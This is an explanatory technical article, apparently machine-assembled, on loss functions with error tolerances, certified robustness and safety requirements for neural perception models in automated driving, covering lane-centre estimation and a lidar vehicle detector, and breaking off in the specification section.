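# Training losses that encode error tolerances and safety requirements for perception models

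## Perception models, labels and the limits of exact targets

A perception model is a neural network that estimates facts about the surroundings from camera images, lidar scans (distances measured with laser pulses) or other sensor data. In an automated car, for example, the model estimates the position of the lane or the outline of a pedestrian from a camera image, and the path-planning software uses that estimate to steer or brake.

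Engineers train the network on recorded examples labeled with the correct answers. A single number, the loss, measures how far the network's estimates are from those answers. The most common losses reach zero only when the estimate and the answer match exactly, which hardly ever happens in practice. Other losses allow a stated error or express a safety requirement directly, and reach zero as soon as the estimate is within that error or meets that requirement.

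### Outputs and labels

The simplest output is a number. In *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, Cheng (2019) trained a network to estimate the horizontal pixel position of the centre of the car's own lane, which is a regression task. Other networks output a class probability, such as the probability that a car is present or that an object is a stop sign, and the detector reports an object when this probability exceeds a class threshold, τ.

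Detectors also output a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses an object. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a traffic-sign detector whose first stage produces four coordinates for the corners of each box, in camera-image pixels, and whose second stage classifies the contents. Other detectors work in bird's-eye view, a map of the scene from directly above, where a box has a length, a width and an orientation on the ground. The lidar-based car detector in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) is one example. A planner can use metres on the ground directly, whereas a pixel covers more of the road at greater distances from the camera.

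A label is the value or box recorded as correct for a training example. Labels are also called "ground truth", but they can be wrong. People draw many of them by hand, and *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) describes that work as error-prone, with boxes especially hard to draw. A training set consists of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of inputs and labels. Training is a search for a function h that approximates the unknown function f assumed to have produced the labels.

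### How a loss changes the network

The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. For each weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and the list of all these rates is the gradient. Training moves every weight a small step against its rate:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a toy network with one weight, w = 3, that multiplies its input by w. For an input of 2 it predicts 6. If the label is 10, the squared error is 16 and its derivative with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. With η = 0.05 the weight rises to 3.8, the prediction to 7.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. A real network repeats this for millions of weights over many batches of examples. Where the loss is flat the gradient is zero, and an example in that region no longer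 changes anything. Losses with a tolerance depend on this property.

Mean squared error is the usual loss for regression. With predictions ŷᵢ and labels yᵢ for N examples,

MSE = (1/N) · Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose the lane-centre labels for three images are 640, 650 and 640 pixels and the network predicts 642, 655 and 630. The errors are 2, 5 and −10, their squares are 4, 25 and 100, and the mean squared error is 43. The third image contributes more than three quarters of the total squared error.

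For class probabilities the usual loss is cross-entropy. With a label y of 1 (object present) or 0 (absent) and a predicted probability p,

CE = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

If a car is present and the network gives it a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, about 0.22. The loss is about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and about 1.61 at 0.2. It never reaches zero, because the function that commonly produces the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it. Training therefore keeps raising the car's probability from 0.8 towards 0.99, even though a detector with a threshold of 0.5 already reports the car.

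With more than two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the correct one. In the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 does less harm than reading it as 70. Cross-entropy has no term for that difference. If the network gives "40" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61 however the remaining 0.8 is split among the other classes.

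### Why the error stays above zero

The most obvious obstacle to exact targets is that labels are inconsistent. Cheng reports that when someone marks the lane centre twice on the same 1280-pixel-wide image, the two marks commonly differ by 10 pixels, especially when the person works fast. He calls these trials very preliminary and gives no counts, so the figure indicates only the rough scale of the inconsistency.

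It is enough to show the effect. Let the two labels for one image be 635 and 645, and let the network predict c. The mean squared error is

½ · [(c − 635)² + (c − 645)²] = (c − 640)² + 25

The best prediction is 640, where the error is 25. No network can do better, however large, because one image yields one prediction. For two labels a distance d apart, the minimum error is d²/4. At 640 the gradients from the two labels cancel, but training usually uses small batches, and a batch that contains only one of the two labels still pulls the prediction towards it. With a tolerance of 5 pixels either side, a prediction of 640 would incur no loss for either label, so neither would pull it away.

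Sensors add a second limit. An image of a pedestrian behind a parked van does not show where her feet are, so whoever draws the box has to guess. Gauerhof and colleagues trained a pedestrian detector on JAAD, a public set of videos filmed from inside cars, and measured its log-average miss rate, the share of pedestrians it missed, averaged over several levels of false alarms. The rate was 7.96 per cent for unobstructed pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall. For those 50 to 75 pixels tall it was 46.78 per cent, and 62.18 per cent when something hid more than three quarters of them. These figures also reflect the weaknesses of one network and one dataset, so they do not isolate the limit set by the camera.

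A network must use the same finite set of weights for every image. A large enough network can memorise its training labels wherever they do not contradict each other, and its training loss can then come close to zero. But it also memorises the labellers' mistakes, and the purpose of training is good performance on images the network has not seen. Exact matching can also work against safety. If two nearly identical video frames have labels 10 pixels apart, a network that fits both must change its output sharply in response to a tiny change in the image, whereas engineers of safety-critical systems want similar outputs for similar inputs.

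Cheng concludes in his paper on the car detector that demonstrating a zero loss with standard loss functions is almost impossible. This matters because the remaining loss is hard to interpret. A mean squared error of 25 can come from a network that is 5 pixels off on every image, or from one that is perfect on 99 images and 50 pixels off on the hundredth. The 5-pixel errors may be harmless for lane keeping, but the 50-pixel error puts the car's estimate of its lane in the wrong place.

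### Where an acceptable error comes from

A tolerance, Δ, is the largest acceptable deviation from the label, and engineers set it separately for each output. Cheng says it can come from the quality contract between a car maker and its supplier or from the spread among labellers. A contractual tolerance has been agreed and can be enforced, but agreement alone does not make it safe. The spread among labellers sets a lower limit. In the example above, any tolerance under 5 pixels would still leave one of the two labels unsatisfied.

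The planner sets an upper limit on Δ. Some collision-avoidance algorithms keep a fixed clearance, the planner buffer, around every predicted box and otherwise treat the box as exact. Cheng explains that if the real object extends beyond its predicted box by more than the buffer, the planner can steer into it without detecting a conflict. With a buffer of 30 centimetres, for example, an error of 20 centimetres is harmless, but one of 40 may cause a collision. The labellers' spread can be wider than the buffer, in which case no choice of Δ will work and someone has to enlarge the buffer or improve the labels. Better labelling can help considerably. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study by Krause and colleagues in which the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors after three retinal specialists settled their disagreements by adjudication instead of majority vote.

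Engineers can also derive a tolerance from the behaviour of the controller that uses the estimate, or take it from written safety requirements. AMLAS describes how to derive such a requirement from a hazard. The engineers start from what the whole vehicle must do, work out what the perception component must contribute, and then translate that into quantities they can measure on a model. Both the guidance and the case study behind it use the example of a vehicle that must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and the numbers below follow from that requirement.

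| Quantity | Requirement | Source | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the crossing | Correct detection at 50 m | Gauerhof and colleagues | Comfortable stop from 60 km/h on a damp road |
| Missed detections | No more than 1 frame in 5 | Gauerhof and colleagues | The next component ignores single-frame changes |
| Position on the ground | Within 50 cm | Gauerhof and colleagues | Judged a sufficient safety margin |
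| Position in the image | Within 5 pixels | Hawkins and colleagues | Offered as an example |
| Presence of a person | Accuracy of at least 0.93 | Hawkins and colleagues | Offered as an example |
| Size of the box | At most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian | Both | Very large boxes would mark free space as occupied |

The reasons for these figures vary in strength. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking takes off about 20 km/h per second. At that rate a car stops from 60 km/h in three seconds and 25 metres. The paper does not explain the other half of the 50 metres, which may allow for reaction time. They chose the 50 centimetres by judgement, without a calculation. The 5 pixels are harder still to interpret, because the physical size they correspond to changes with distance. For a camera 1280 pixels wide with a 50-degree field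 of view, 5 pixels correspond to roughly 18 centimetres at 50 metres and under 4 centimetres at 10 metres. A fixed pixel tolerance is therefore strictest for the nearest pedestrians, which may or may not be what the planner needs.

Gauerhof and colleagues apply the 10 per cent rule to the labels in the training data, while AMLAS applies it to the boxes that the model produces. This matters for any loss that measures deviation from the label, because the two errors can compound. If a label is 10 per cent too tall and the prediction may exceed the label by another 10 per cent, the predicted box can be 21 per cent taller than the pedestrian. The tolerance therefore has to include labelling rules. AMLAS gives the example of a requirement to place pedestrians within 50 centimetres, which is ambiguous until labellers know which point of the body to record. It suggests the extremity closest to the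 roadway.

For road vehicles, two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are relevant to such numbers. ISO 21448 (2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction, as when a working camera and a correctly running model still miss a pedestrian. Developers must identify these insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, set criteria for acceptable remaining risk, and test against those criteria. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800), first published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI systems. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard.

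ISO/PAS 8800 gives a method for deriving requirements but no universal figures, on the grounds that applications differ too much and the technology changes too fast. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British Standards Institution, describes what developers must do. They must trace each AI safety requirement back to a requirement on the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a known cause of failure. They must also justify that the refined requirements are adequate, and tell the engineers of the surrounding system wherever the model falls short or meets a requirement for only part of its possible inputs. For example, they would have to trace a tolerance of 5 pixels in writing to a source such as the planner buffer, and tell the vehicle's engineers if the model keeps to it only in daylight.

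### Requirement, metric and loss

A requirement is a condition that must hold for the system to be safe. A metric is a measurement on test data that serves as evidence that the requirement is met. A loss is the quantity that training minimizes. People often use one number for all three, but the stop-sign example of Paterson and colleagues shows how much the three can differ.

They require the detector to correctly find a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, to have less than a 1 per cent chance per frame of reporting a sign where none exists, and to report a position within 1.2 metres of the true one. They also require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This metric combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects found, over a range of thresholds, and averages over classes. A report counts as correct only if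 its box overlaps the label sufficiently. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67.

IoU is a poor measure of position error in metres. A sign 75 centimetres wide whose box lands 80 centimetres to one side has an IoU of zero, yet it meets the 1.2-metre requirement. Conversely, a box centred on the sign but 5 per cent too large in both dimensions has an IoU of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.90. If the car infers distance from apparent size, that box puts a sign at 80 metres almost 4 metres too close, about three times the permitted error. Paterson and colleagues recognise this problem and ask developers to compute distances from the video and show that the threshold ensures all three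 requirements are met. They use 0.90 to illustrate the procedure and report no test of a trained detector against it.

Ambiguous wording also causes problems. In Hawkins's version of the same example, where no sign exists the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read alongside the journal paper, this means that the component must correctly report no stop sign in more than 99 per cent of such frames. But the literal wording forbids only false detections that the model makes with more than 99 per cent confidence, which is a much weaker requirement and would lead to a different loss.

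A metric can seldom be used as a loss unchanged. The count of missed signs changes in whole steps, so a slight change in a weight usually has no effect on it, and the resulting zero gradient provides no direction for training. IoU has the same defect when two boxes do not touch, because it stays at zero even as the prediction moves closer. Engineers therefore train on a smoother loss, often squared error or a variant of it for the coordinates and cross-entropy for the class, and check the metric afterwards. The accuracy figure of 0.93 in AMLAS shows why this check needs care. If accuracy means the share of correct answers and 95 per cent of the test images show nobody in the defined area, a detector that never reports a person scores 0.95. Hawkins and colleagues themselves warn against relying on a single measure.

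Sometimes the metric is missing. Gauerhof and colleagues specified the limit of one missed frame in five but could not test it, because they had no processing pipeline to produce the evidence. Most pedestrians in their videos were also much closer to the car than the 50 metres at which the requirement applies.

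## Lane-centre estimation with a tolerance interval

Cheng's lane-centre network uses direct perception, in which a network maps a camera image directly to the few quantities a driving controller needs, such as the curvature of the road or the distance to the vehicle ahead. Cheng defined a loss for such networks that is zero when the prediction is within a tolerance of the label. He then extended it so that a zero loss also gives a guarantee for inputs that differ slightly from the training images.

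### The tolerance loss

For one output with prediction ŷ, label y and tolerance Δ, the error is the distance from the prediction to the interval [y − Δ, y + Δ]:

e(ŷ, y) = 0 if |ŷ − y| ≤ Δ

e(ŷ, y) = |ŷ − y| − Δ otherwise

The tolerance loss squares this error, adds the squares over all outputs j of the network and averages over the N training examples:

L = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ e(ŷᵢⱼ, yᵢⱼ)²

Suppose the label is 640 pixels and the tolerance is 10. Predictions of 632, 655 and 670 miss the label by 8, 15 and 30 pixels. Their squared errors are 64, 225 and 900, while the tolerance loss assigns them 0, 25 and 400. The prediction of 632 no longer influences training. For both losses, the gradient with respect to the prediction is proportional to the quantity being squared, so the gradient for 670 is four times the gradient for 655 under the tolerance loss, compared with twice under squared error.

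When Δ = 0, the interval shrinks to the label itself, the error becomes |ŷ − y| and the loss becomes the mean squared error. An engineer can therefore start with ordinary training and add a tolerance later by raising Δ above zero. Cheng also rewrites the two cases using TensorFlow's clipping operations so that the loss runs efficiently on a graphics processor.

### Origins in support vector regression

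The idea of ignoring small errors is older than deep learning. Vladimir Vapnik introduced it for support vector regression, a method of the 1990s that fits a function to data points, as *Support Vector Machines in High Energy Physics* (2008) records. His ε-insensitive loss is

max(|y − f(x)| − ε, 0)

where ε plays the part of Δ. In the description in *Universum Learning for SVM Regression* (2016), the function runs through the middle of a tube that extends ε to either side. Examples inside the tube cost nothing, and examples outside it cost an amount proportional to their distance from the tube. Only the examples on the edge of the tube or outside it, the support vectors, determine the fitted function. The user chooses ε, and a wider tube usually leaves fewer support vectors and a simpler formula for the result.

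In support vector regression, as *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) presents it, there may also be no linear function that fits every example to within ε. The method therefore gives each example a slack variable, which measures how far its error exceeds ε, and minimises the sum of these variables plus a penalty on large weights.

Cheng presents his loss as an extension of mean squared error and cites none of this literature. Unlike Vapnik's loss, his squares the amount by which the error exceeds the tolerance. *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (2024), a theoretical study of when minimising one loss also minimises another, uses a different squared form, max((ŷ − y)² − ε², 0). For an error of 12 pixels and a tolerance of 10, Vapnik's loss is 2, Cheng's is 4 and the other squared form is 44. All three losses are zero for the same predictions, but they lead to different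 results when the network cannot bring every prediction within the tolerance.

### Effect on the fitted value

Cheng writes that training with the tolerance loss "intuitively emphasizes reducing the worst case". To check how far this is true, suppose four images look so alike that the network predicts the same value, c, for all of them, and that their labels are 100, 100, 100 and 130. Squared error is smallest when c is the average label, 107.5.

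With a tolerance of 10, three of the labels accept any value from 90 to 110 and the fourth accepts any value from 120 to 140. No prediction satisfies all four. Between 110 and 120 the total squared excess is

3 · (c − 110)² + (120 − c)²

which is smallest where 3 · (c − 110) = 120 − c, at c = 112.5. The largest miss falls from 22.5 to 17.5, so the claim about the worst case holds in this example. But the number of violations rises. At 107.5 three of the four labels are within tolerance, and at 112.5 none of them is. Cheng's loss prefers four moderate violations, of 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, to a single violation of 12.5, because the squares of the four add up to only 75 and the square of the single one is 156.

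| Loss | Fitted value | Largest miss | Labels outside the tolerance of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 107.5 | 22.5 | 1 of 4 |
| Cheng's tolerance loss | 112.5 | 17.5 | 4 of 4 |
| Vapnik's ε-insensitive loss | 110 | 20 | 1 of 4 |
| Squared form with ε² subtracted | 110 | 20 | 1 of 4 |
| Huber loss, threshold 10 | 103.3 | 26.7 | 1 of 4 |

The Huber loss in the last row is quadratic for small errors and linear for errors above its threshold, which limits the influence of a distant label. Vapnik's loss is also linear outside the tube, and in this example it moves the prediction only as far as the edge of the range that is within tolerance of all three agreeing labels.

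In this example, Cheng's loss gives a fitted value of 107.5 + Δ/2 for every tolerance Δ up to 15. At Δ = 15, the fitted value is 115, halfway between the two extreme labels, and the loss is zero. With a larger tolerance, a range of predictions has zero loss.

Whether the shift towards 130 helps depends on why that label differs. If the lane centre is at 130 in the fourth image, a smaller error there may matter more than slightly larger errors in the other three. If the labeller made a mistake and the true value is 100, the network's real error grows from 7.5 to 12.5 pixels and exceeds the tolerance. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (Ghosh and Jana, 2026) describes mean squared error as highly sensitive to outliers and contaminated data. The tolerance loss is even more sensitive in this example, because the three correct labels add no loss until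 the prediction passes 110. The tolerance absorbs ordinary scatter among labellers, but it gives gross labelling mistakes more influence. Ghosh and Jana replace squared error with a family of losses for which they prove that a single outlier has only a bounded influence. An engineer who keeps the tolerance loss can use it to look for labelling mistakes by inspecting the images whose excess remains large late in training.

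Because the loss is flat within the tolerance, a network that places every lane centre 9 pixels too far left has zero loss at a tolerance of 10 pixels, as does a network whose errors scatter evenly to both sides within that tolerance. A steering controller can average out some of the scattered errors over successive frames, but a constant offset may hold the car to one side of the lane. Squared error removes such an offset because its only minimum is at the average label. *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* proves that, for some distributions of labels, a prediction shifted by ε is as good as the average under the squared ε-insensitive loss. The chosen Δ must therefore be acceptable as a permanent error on every frame, not just as an occasional one.

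### Bounds for perturbed features

Engineers call a network robust if similar inputs give similar outputs. For a classifier this has an obvious meaning, since the class should stay the same. For a numerical output someone has to decide how much change still counts as the same, and Cheng uses Δ for this purpose too. He tests robustness on the features, the internal numbers that one layer passes to the next, and limits the change in each feature to a perturbation bound, ξ (his paper writes κ). For each training image his method works as follows:

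1. The network processes the image up to a chosen layer and produces the features that enter this layer.
2. Each feature v becomes an interval [v − ξ, v + ξ].
3. The method carries these intervals through the remaining layers and obtains an interval [L, U] that contains every output the altered features could produce.
4. The loss penalises the parts of [L, U] that lie outside [y − Δ, y + Δ].

The third step is bound propagation, and Cheng uses its simplest form, interval arithmetic. Most layers multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights W and add constants b. Let μ be the centre of an interval and r its radius, half its width. The layer then produces an interval with centre μ′ and radius r′, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives as

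μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| · r

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. A negative weight turns an interval around but does not make it narrower. Between these layers the network applies an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of the interval is enough.

A toy network has two features, 4 and 1, and ξ = 0.5. The next layer computes their sum and their difference, each with radius 1. The sum has centre 5, so it lies in [4, 6], and the difference has centre 3, so it lies in [2, 4]. Both intervals are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. If the output is the sum minus the difference, interval arithmetic gives it centre 2 and radius 2, or the interval [0, 4].

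The true range is only half as wide, because the sum minus the difference is always twice the second feature. That feature lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the output can vary only from 1 to 3. An output of 4 would need a sum of 6, which requires the first feature to be 4.5, and a difference of 2, which requires it to be 3.5. Interval arithmetic does not track such dependencies. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) shows how the excess width builds up from layer to layer. This excess can cause false alarms, but it cannot hide a violation.

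Cheng measures the overflow as the distance from the centre of each part of [L, U] outside the tolerance interval to the edge of the tolerance. In his worked example, the output interval is [−2, 5.5] and the tolerance interval is [−1, 4], so the parts outside are [−2, −1] and [4, 5.5]. Their centres lie 0.5 and 0.75 beyond the tolerance, which gives a total loss of 1.25. The training loss squares this figure, as it does the ordinary tolerance error, so the example contributes about 1.56.

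The same 1.25 is the average of the errors at the two ends of the output interval, (1 + 1.5)/2. Cheng shows that this shortcut works for every arrangement of the two intervals, so a programmer can reuse the ordinary tolerance error, once for L and once for U. When ξ is zero, L and U equal the prediction, and the loss reduces to the original tolerance loss. Cheng therefore proposes training in stages, starting with mean squared error, then introducing the tolerance, and finally increasing ξ.

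The choice of layer affects how much computation the test needs and what it measures. If the perturbation starts at the input, ξ limits the change to each pixel and the intervals must pass through the whole network. If it starts near the output, the intervals pass through only a few layers, however deep the network is. Cheng also argues that features can represent changes to the whole image, such as distortion, which bounds on individual pixels describe poorly.

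A drawback of this choice, which Cheng does not discuss, is that the effect of ξ depends on the scale of the features. If training multiplies all the features by ten and divides the next layer's weights by ten, every prediction stays the same, but the output intervals shrink to a tenth of their width. The loss can therefore fall without making the model more robust to changes in the image. An engineer could prevent this by freezing the earlier layers or by setting ξ relative to the typical size of the features.

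### What a zero loss guarantees

Cheng proves a guarantee for when the extended loss is exactly zero on the whole training set. If a new image's features at the chosen layer all lie within ξ of those of some training image, the network's output for the new image lies within Δ of that training image's label. This holds because the intervals for the training image include the new image's features, and the resulting output interval lies inside the tolerance.

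The condition on the features is demanding because an image of a different stretch of road would have to match some training image to within ξ in every feature. Cheng does not report how often this happens, and he acknowledges that even a perfectly trained network would not give sufficient assurance for images far from the training data. Software in the car could check the condition for each frame by comparing the frame's features with stored ones, but it could only report that the guarantee does not apply to frames without a match.

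If the label is wrong, the guarantee is centred on the wrong value. Suppose the true lane centre is at 100 but the label is 130. A zero loss with Δ = 10 then proves that the network will output at least 120 for that image and for all images with sufficiently similar features, so the output is provably wrong by at least 20 pixels.

Cheng remarks in passing that in practice the loss never approaches zero, and that engineers can therefore make up for loose interval bounds by using a smaller ξ. So the guarantee for the full training set did not apply to his networks. It still holds around any training image whose own loss is zero, but he does not report how many images met that condition.

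A small remaining loss still limits how far the output can be from the label. The loss before squaring is the average of the errors at the two ends of the output interval, so neither error can be more than twice that average. If an image has a remaining loss of 0.5 pixels before squaring, its output stays within Δ + 1 pixels of the label for any permitted change of its features. This limit has to be calculated from each image's own loss, because the average over many images can be small even when a few have large violations.

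Squaring also makes a loss of exactly zero hard to reach. The gradient shrinks as the prediction approaches the edge of the tolerance, so each training step removes only a fraction of the remaining excess. If every step removes a tenth, an excess of 5 pixels is still about 0.03 pixels after 50 steps. Training with a tolerance of 9 pixels and checking the result against 10 would avoid this problem, but it would not help with contradictory labels or loose bounds.

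### The lane-centre experiment

Cheng tested the method on TuSimple, a public set of motorway images with marked lane lines. He wrote a script that finds the nearest lane markings to the left and right of the image centre, 500 pixels from the top, and records the midpoint between them as the label. The script skips images where it cannot find both markings. He duplicated images whose lane centre lay at least 100 pixels from the middle of the image to give these rare cases more weight. The network received a cropped greyscale image at a quarter of the original resolution, 320 by 128 pixels, so a tolerance of 10 pixels in the original image is only 2.5 pixels in the network's input.

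He trained 20 networks with mean squared error for 30 passes through the data, each from a different random starting point. He then trained the best six for ten more passes using the extended loss, with Δ = 10 and ξ = 0.01 at a layer near the output. Their average accuracy stayed about the same.

To compare robustness, Cheng attacked each network with the fast gradient sign method. This method finds whether brightening or darkening each pixel increases the error, then changes every pixel by the same amount in that direction. For images on which the prediction had been perfect, he measured the smallest change per pixel that moved the prediction by 80 pixels. He treated two networks as roughly equal on an image if the required changes differed by less than 0.05 on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1, which is about 6 of the usual 255 brightness levels.

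For models 1 and 6, a large share of the images needed a stronger attack after the additional training. But model 2 did not improve significantly, since its two versions needed similar changes on most images.

The additional training may itself account for part of the gain, because the original networks did not receive ten more passes with mean squared error. The attack takes a single step, and a multi-step attack might succeed with smaller changes. The threshold of 80 pixels is eight times the tolerance, so the test does not measure how often a perturbed prediction leaves the tolerance interval. Cheng does not say whether the attacked images were outside the training set. He describes his results as a promising first indication and calls for tests on more datasets and a systematic study of Δ, ξ and the choice of layer.

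### Certified training since 2019

Cheng's extended loss belongs to certified training, a line of research that aims to produce provably robust networks. Its counterpart, adversarial training, attacks the network during training and minimises the loss on the altered inputs. This can underestimate the worst-case loss because an attack may miss the worst input. Certified training instead uses bounds that cover all permitted inputs, which usually overestimate the worst-case loss.

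Most of this research concerns image classifiers. *CTBENCH* (2024) is a benchmark that reimplements and tunes the leading methods. Its tests on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, permitted changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. A certified method called MTL-IBP classified 99.18 per cent of unaltered digits correctly, against 99.50 per cent for standard training. Another certified method, TAPS, reached a certified accuracy of 98.52 per cent, the share of test images for which its answer was proved correct under every permitted change. A network trained adversarially withstood attacks on 98.95 per cent of the images, but its certified accuracy was almost zero. Cheng measured only resistance to attacks, which can therefore be very high even when such proof is possible for almost none of the images.

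Photographs are much harder. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, the benchmark's best certified method classified only 36.11 per cent of the images correctly, and the same network's certified accuracy cannot be higher than that. Newer methods have also improved results less than their original publications suggested. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, interval bound propagation in its original 2018 form reached a certified accuracy of 93.80 per cent after careful tuning, and the best newer method reached 93.95 per cent.

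Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reached a similar conclusion by automatically searching for each method's best settings across the range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. They found previously unreported settings that beat published results, and they found that recent advances were smaller than earlier work had claimed. Certified networks are still generally far less accurate on unaltered images than conventionally trained ones. The leading methods still depend on the interval arithmetic that Cheng used. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes this to how well interval arithmetic behaves during optimisation, which outweighs its loose bounds.

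Numerical outputs have received less attention. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) adds random Gaussian noise to the input and uses statistics of the output, such as its mean and variance, to calculate the largest shift that an input change of a given size could cause. It then searches for the largest input change that a certificate can cover. Such a certificate suits a tolerance because an engineer can compare the largest shift with the distance between the prediction and the edge of its interval. But the method certifies a function, whereas Cheng's loss changes the function during training.

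Work on controllers has gone further towards guarantees that hold beyond the training examples. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) trains a controller over an entire region of inputs and splits the difficult parts into smaller pieces, which have tighter bounds. On a simplified two-dimensional quadrotor drone, verification was more than 11 times as fast as with the previous best method, and the region in which the controller provably stabilises the drone was 164 times as large. The approach suits controllers with few inputs, but Cheng's reduced camera image has 40,960 pixels, too many for the space of all such images to be split in the same way.

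Object detectors combine numerical and class outputs, and most of the recent work on them verifies networks that are already trained. *VerifIoU* (2024) introduced interval bounds on the IoU between the predicted box and the label, for a detector that finds runways in images from approaching aircraft. It named certified training for object detection as an open question. According to *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), Nirala and Sarkar addressed this question in 2025 by using interval bounds both to train and to certify a modified detector on runway images of 128 by 128 pixels. Lébé and colleagues consider such formal methods limited in scope and not yet applicable to large detectors and datasets.

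Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent verification results in *IoUCert*. They require the IoU with the label to stay above a threshold for every permitted change to the image, which resembles a tolerance for boxes. They tested an 11-million-parameter runway detector on 50 images for which it was already correct. With a brightness change of up to 0.1, they proved it robust on 40 images and found it not robust on the other 10, taking about 12 minutes per image on average. With a change of up to 0.3, the number of robust images fell to nine. A brightness change affects all pixels together, so it allows far fewer possible images than changing each pixel independently. The method also assumes one object per image.

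Other tests use even smaller images. The detector benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses images of 52 by 52 pixels, and the runway images in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) are 32 by 32 pixels, small enough for current verification methods to handle. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* uses a probabilistic method that scales to practical versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. Brückner and colleagues object that its certificates are unsound, meaning that a network can be certified as robust when it is not.

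Lébé and colleagues limit how strongly each layer of a detector can amplify a change in its input, which improves robustness but does not produce a certificate. They measured mean average precision on the runway images with the FCOS detector. The limits reduced it from 96.5 to 88.8 per cent on unaltered images, but raised it from 16.0 to 67.1 per cent under an attack on the classification. Under an attack on the box positions, it rose from 2.2 to only 37.4 per cent. They had not limited the final layer that computes the box coordinates, because it is still an open question how well networks with such limits can perform regression.

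## Vehicle detection with a critical area near the car

Unlike a lane-centre network, which produces one number per image, a vehicle detector must determine how many vehicles there are and draw a box around each, so its safety requirement must cover missed vehicles as well as inaccurate boxes. In 2020 Cheng developed such a requirement for PIXOR, a detector that finds vehicles in lidar scans. He gave the area close to the car its own specification, its own output layers and a tolerance loss. He also changed the step that turns the network's many raw boxes into one final box per vehicle.

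### How PIXOR produces a box

*PIXOR* (Yang, Luo and Urtasun, 2019) describes the original detector. One lidar sweep contains around 100,000 points. The detector takes those up to 70 metres ahead of the car and 40 metres to either side and sorts them into a grid of 10-centimetre squares seen from above. For each square, the input records which of 35 height slices contain points, whether there are points above or below those slices, and how strongly the surface reflected the laser. PIXOR does not predict the height of a vehicle, because it assumes that all vehicles stand on the same ground.

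The first and larger part of the network, the backbone, turns this grid into features. The second part, the header or output head, turns the features into predictions for a coarser grid of 200 by 175 cells, each 40 centimetres square. Every cell has seven outputs:

- p, the probability that the cell belongs to a vehicle
- cos θ and sin θ, which together give the vehicle's heading θ
- dx and dy, the distances in metres from the cell to the vehicle's centre
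- log w and log l, the logarithms of the vehicle's width and length

If a cell is 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the left, with offsets of 1.2 metres forwards and 0.3 metres to the right, the vehicle's centre is 21.2 metres ahead and 2.7 metres to the left. The heading takes two numbers because a single angle would jump from 180 to −180 degrees, and a loss would treat nearly identical headings on either side of the jump as far apart. The logarithms turn size errors into proportional errors, so one tolerance allows the same percentage error for a small car and a lorry.

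A typical vehicle of 4 by 1.8 metres covers about 45 cells, each of which produces a complete box. Non-max suppression then reduces these boxes to one.

Yang and colleagues train the probability output with the focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to cells the network already classifies well. Without it, the many empty cells would dominate training. They train the six geometry outputs only on cells that belong to a vehicle, using a loss that is quadratic for errors below 1 and linear above. Neither loss has an error tolerance, and both treat a vehicle 5 metres ahead the same as one 65 metres ahead.

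They tested PIXOR on KITTI, a public set of driving recordings with lidar scans and labelled vehicles. Counting a box as correct if its IoU with the label was at least 0.7, they measured an average precision of 87.68 per cent within 30 metres, 60.05 per cent from 30 to 50 metres and 21.62 per cent from 50 to 70 metres. PIXOR is therefore most accurate close to the car, where mistakes are most dangerous. But average precision combines missed vehicles, false alarms and badly placed boxes in one figure, so we can't tell from the 12-point shortfall at close range how often PIXOR missed a vehicle.

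### The specification

Cheng divides the surroundings into a critical area near the car and everything else. In the critical area, the detector must not miss any vehicle, and the error of every bounding box must stay within a stated bound. Ordinary performance is enough elsewhere. Developers have to show that the detector meets the stricter requirements on the training set, and it must also meet them when the network's internal features change slightly.

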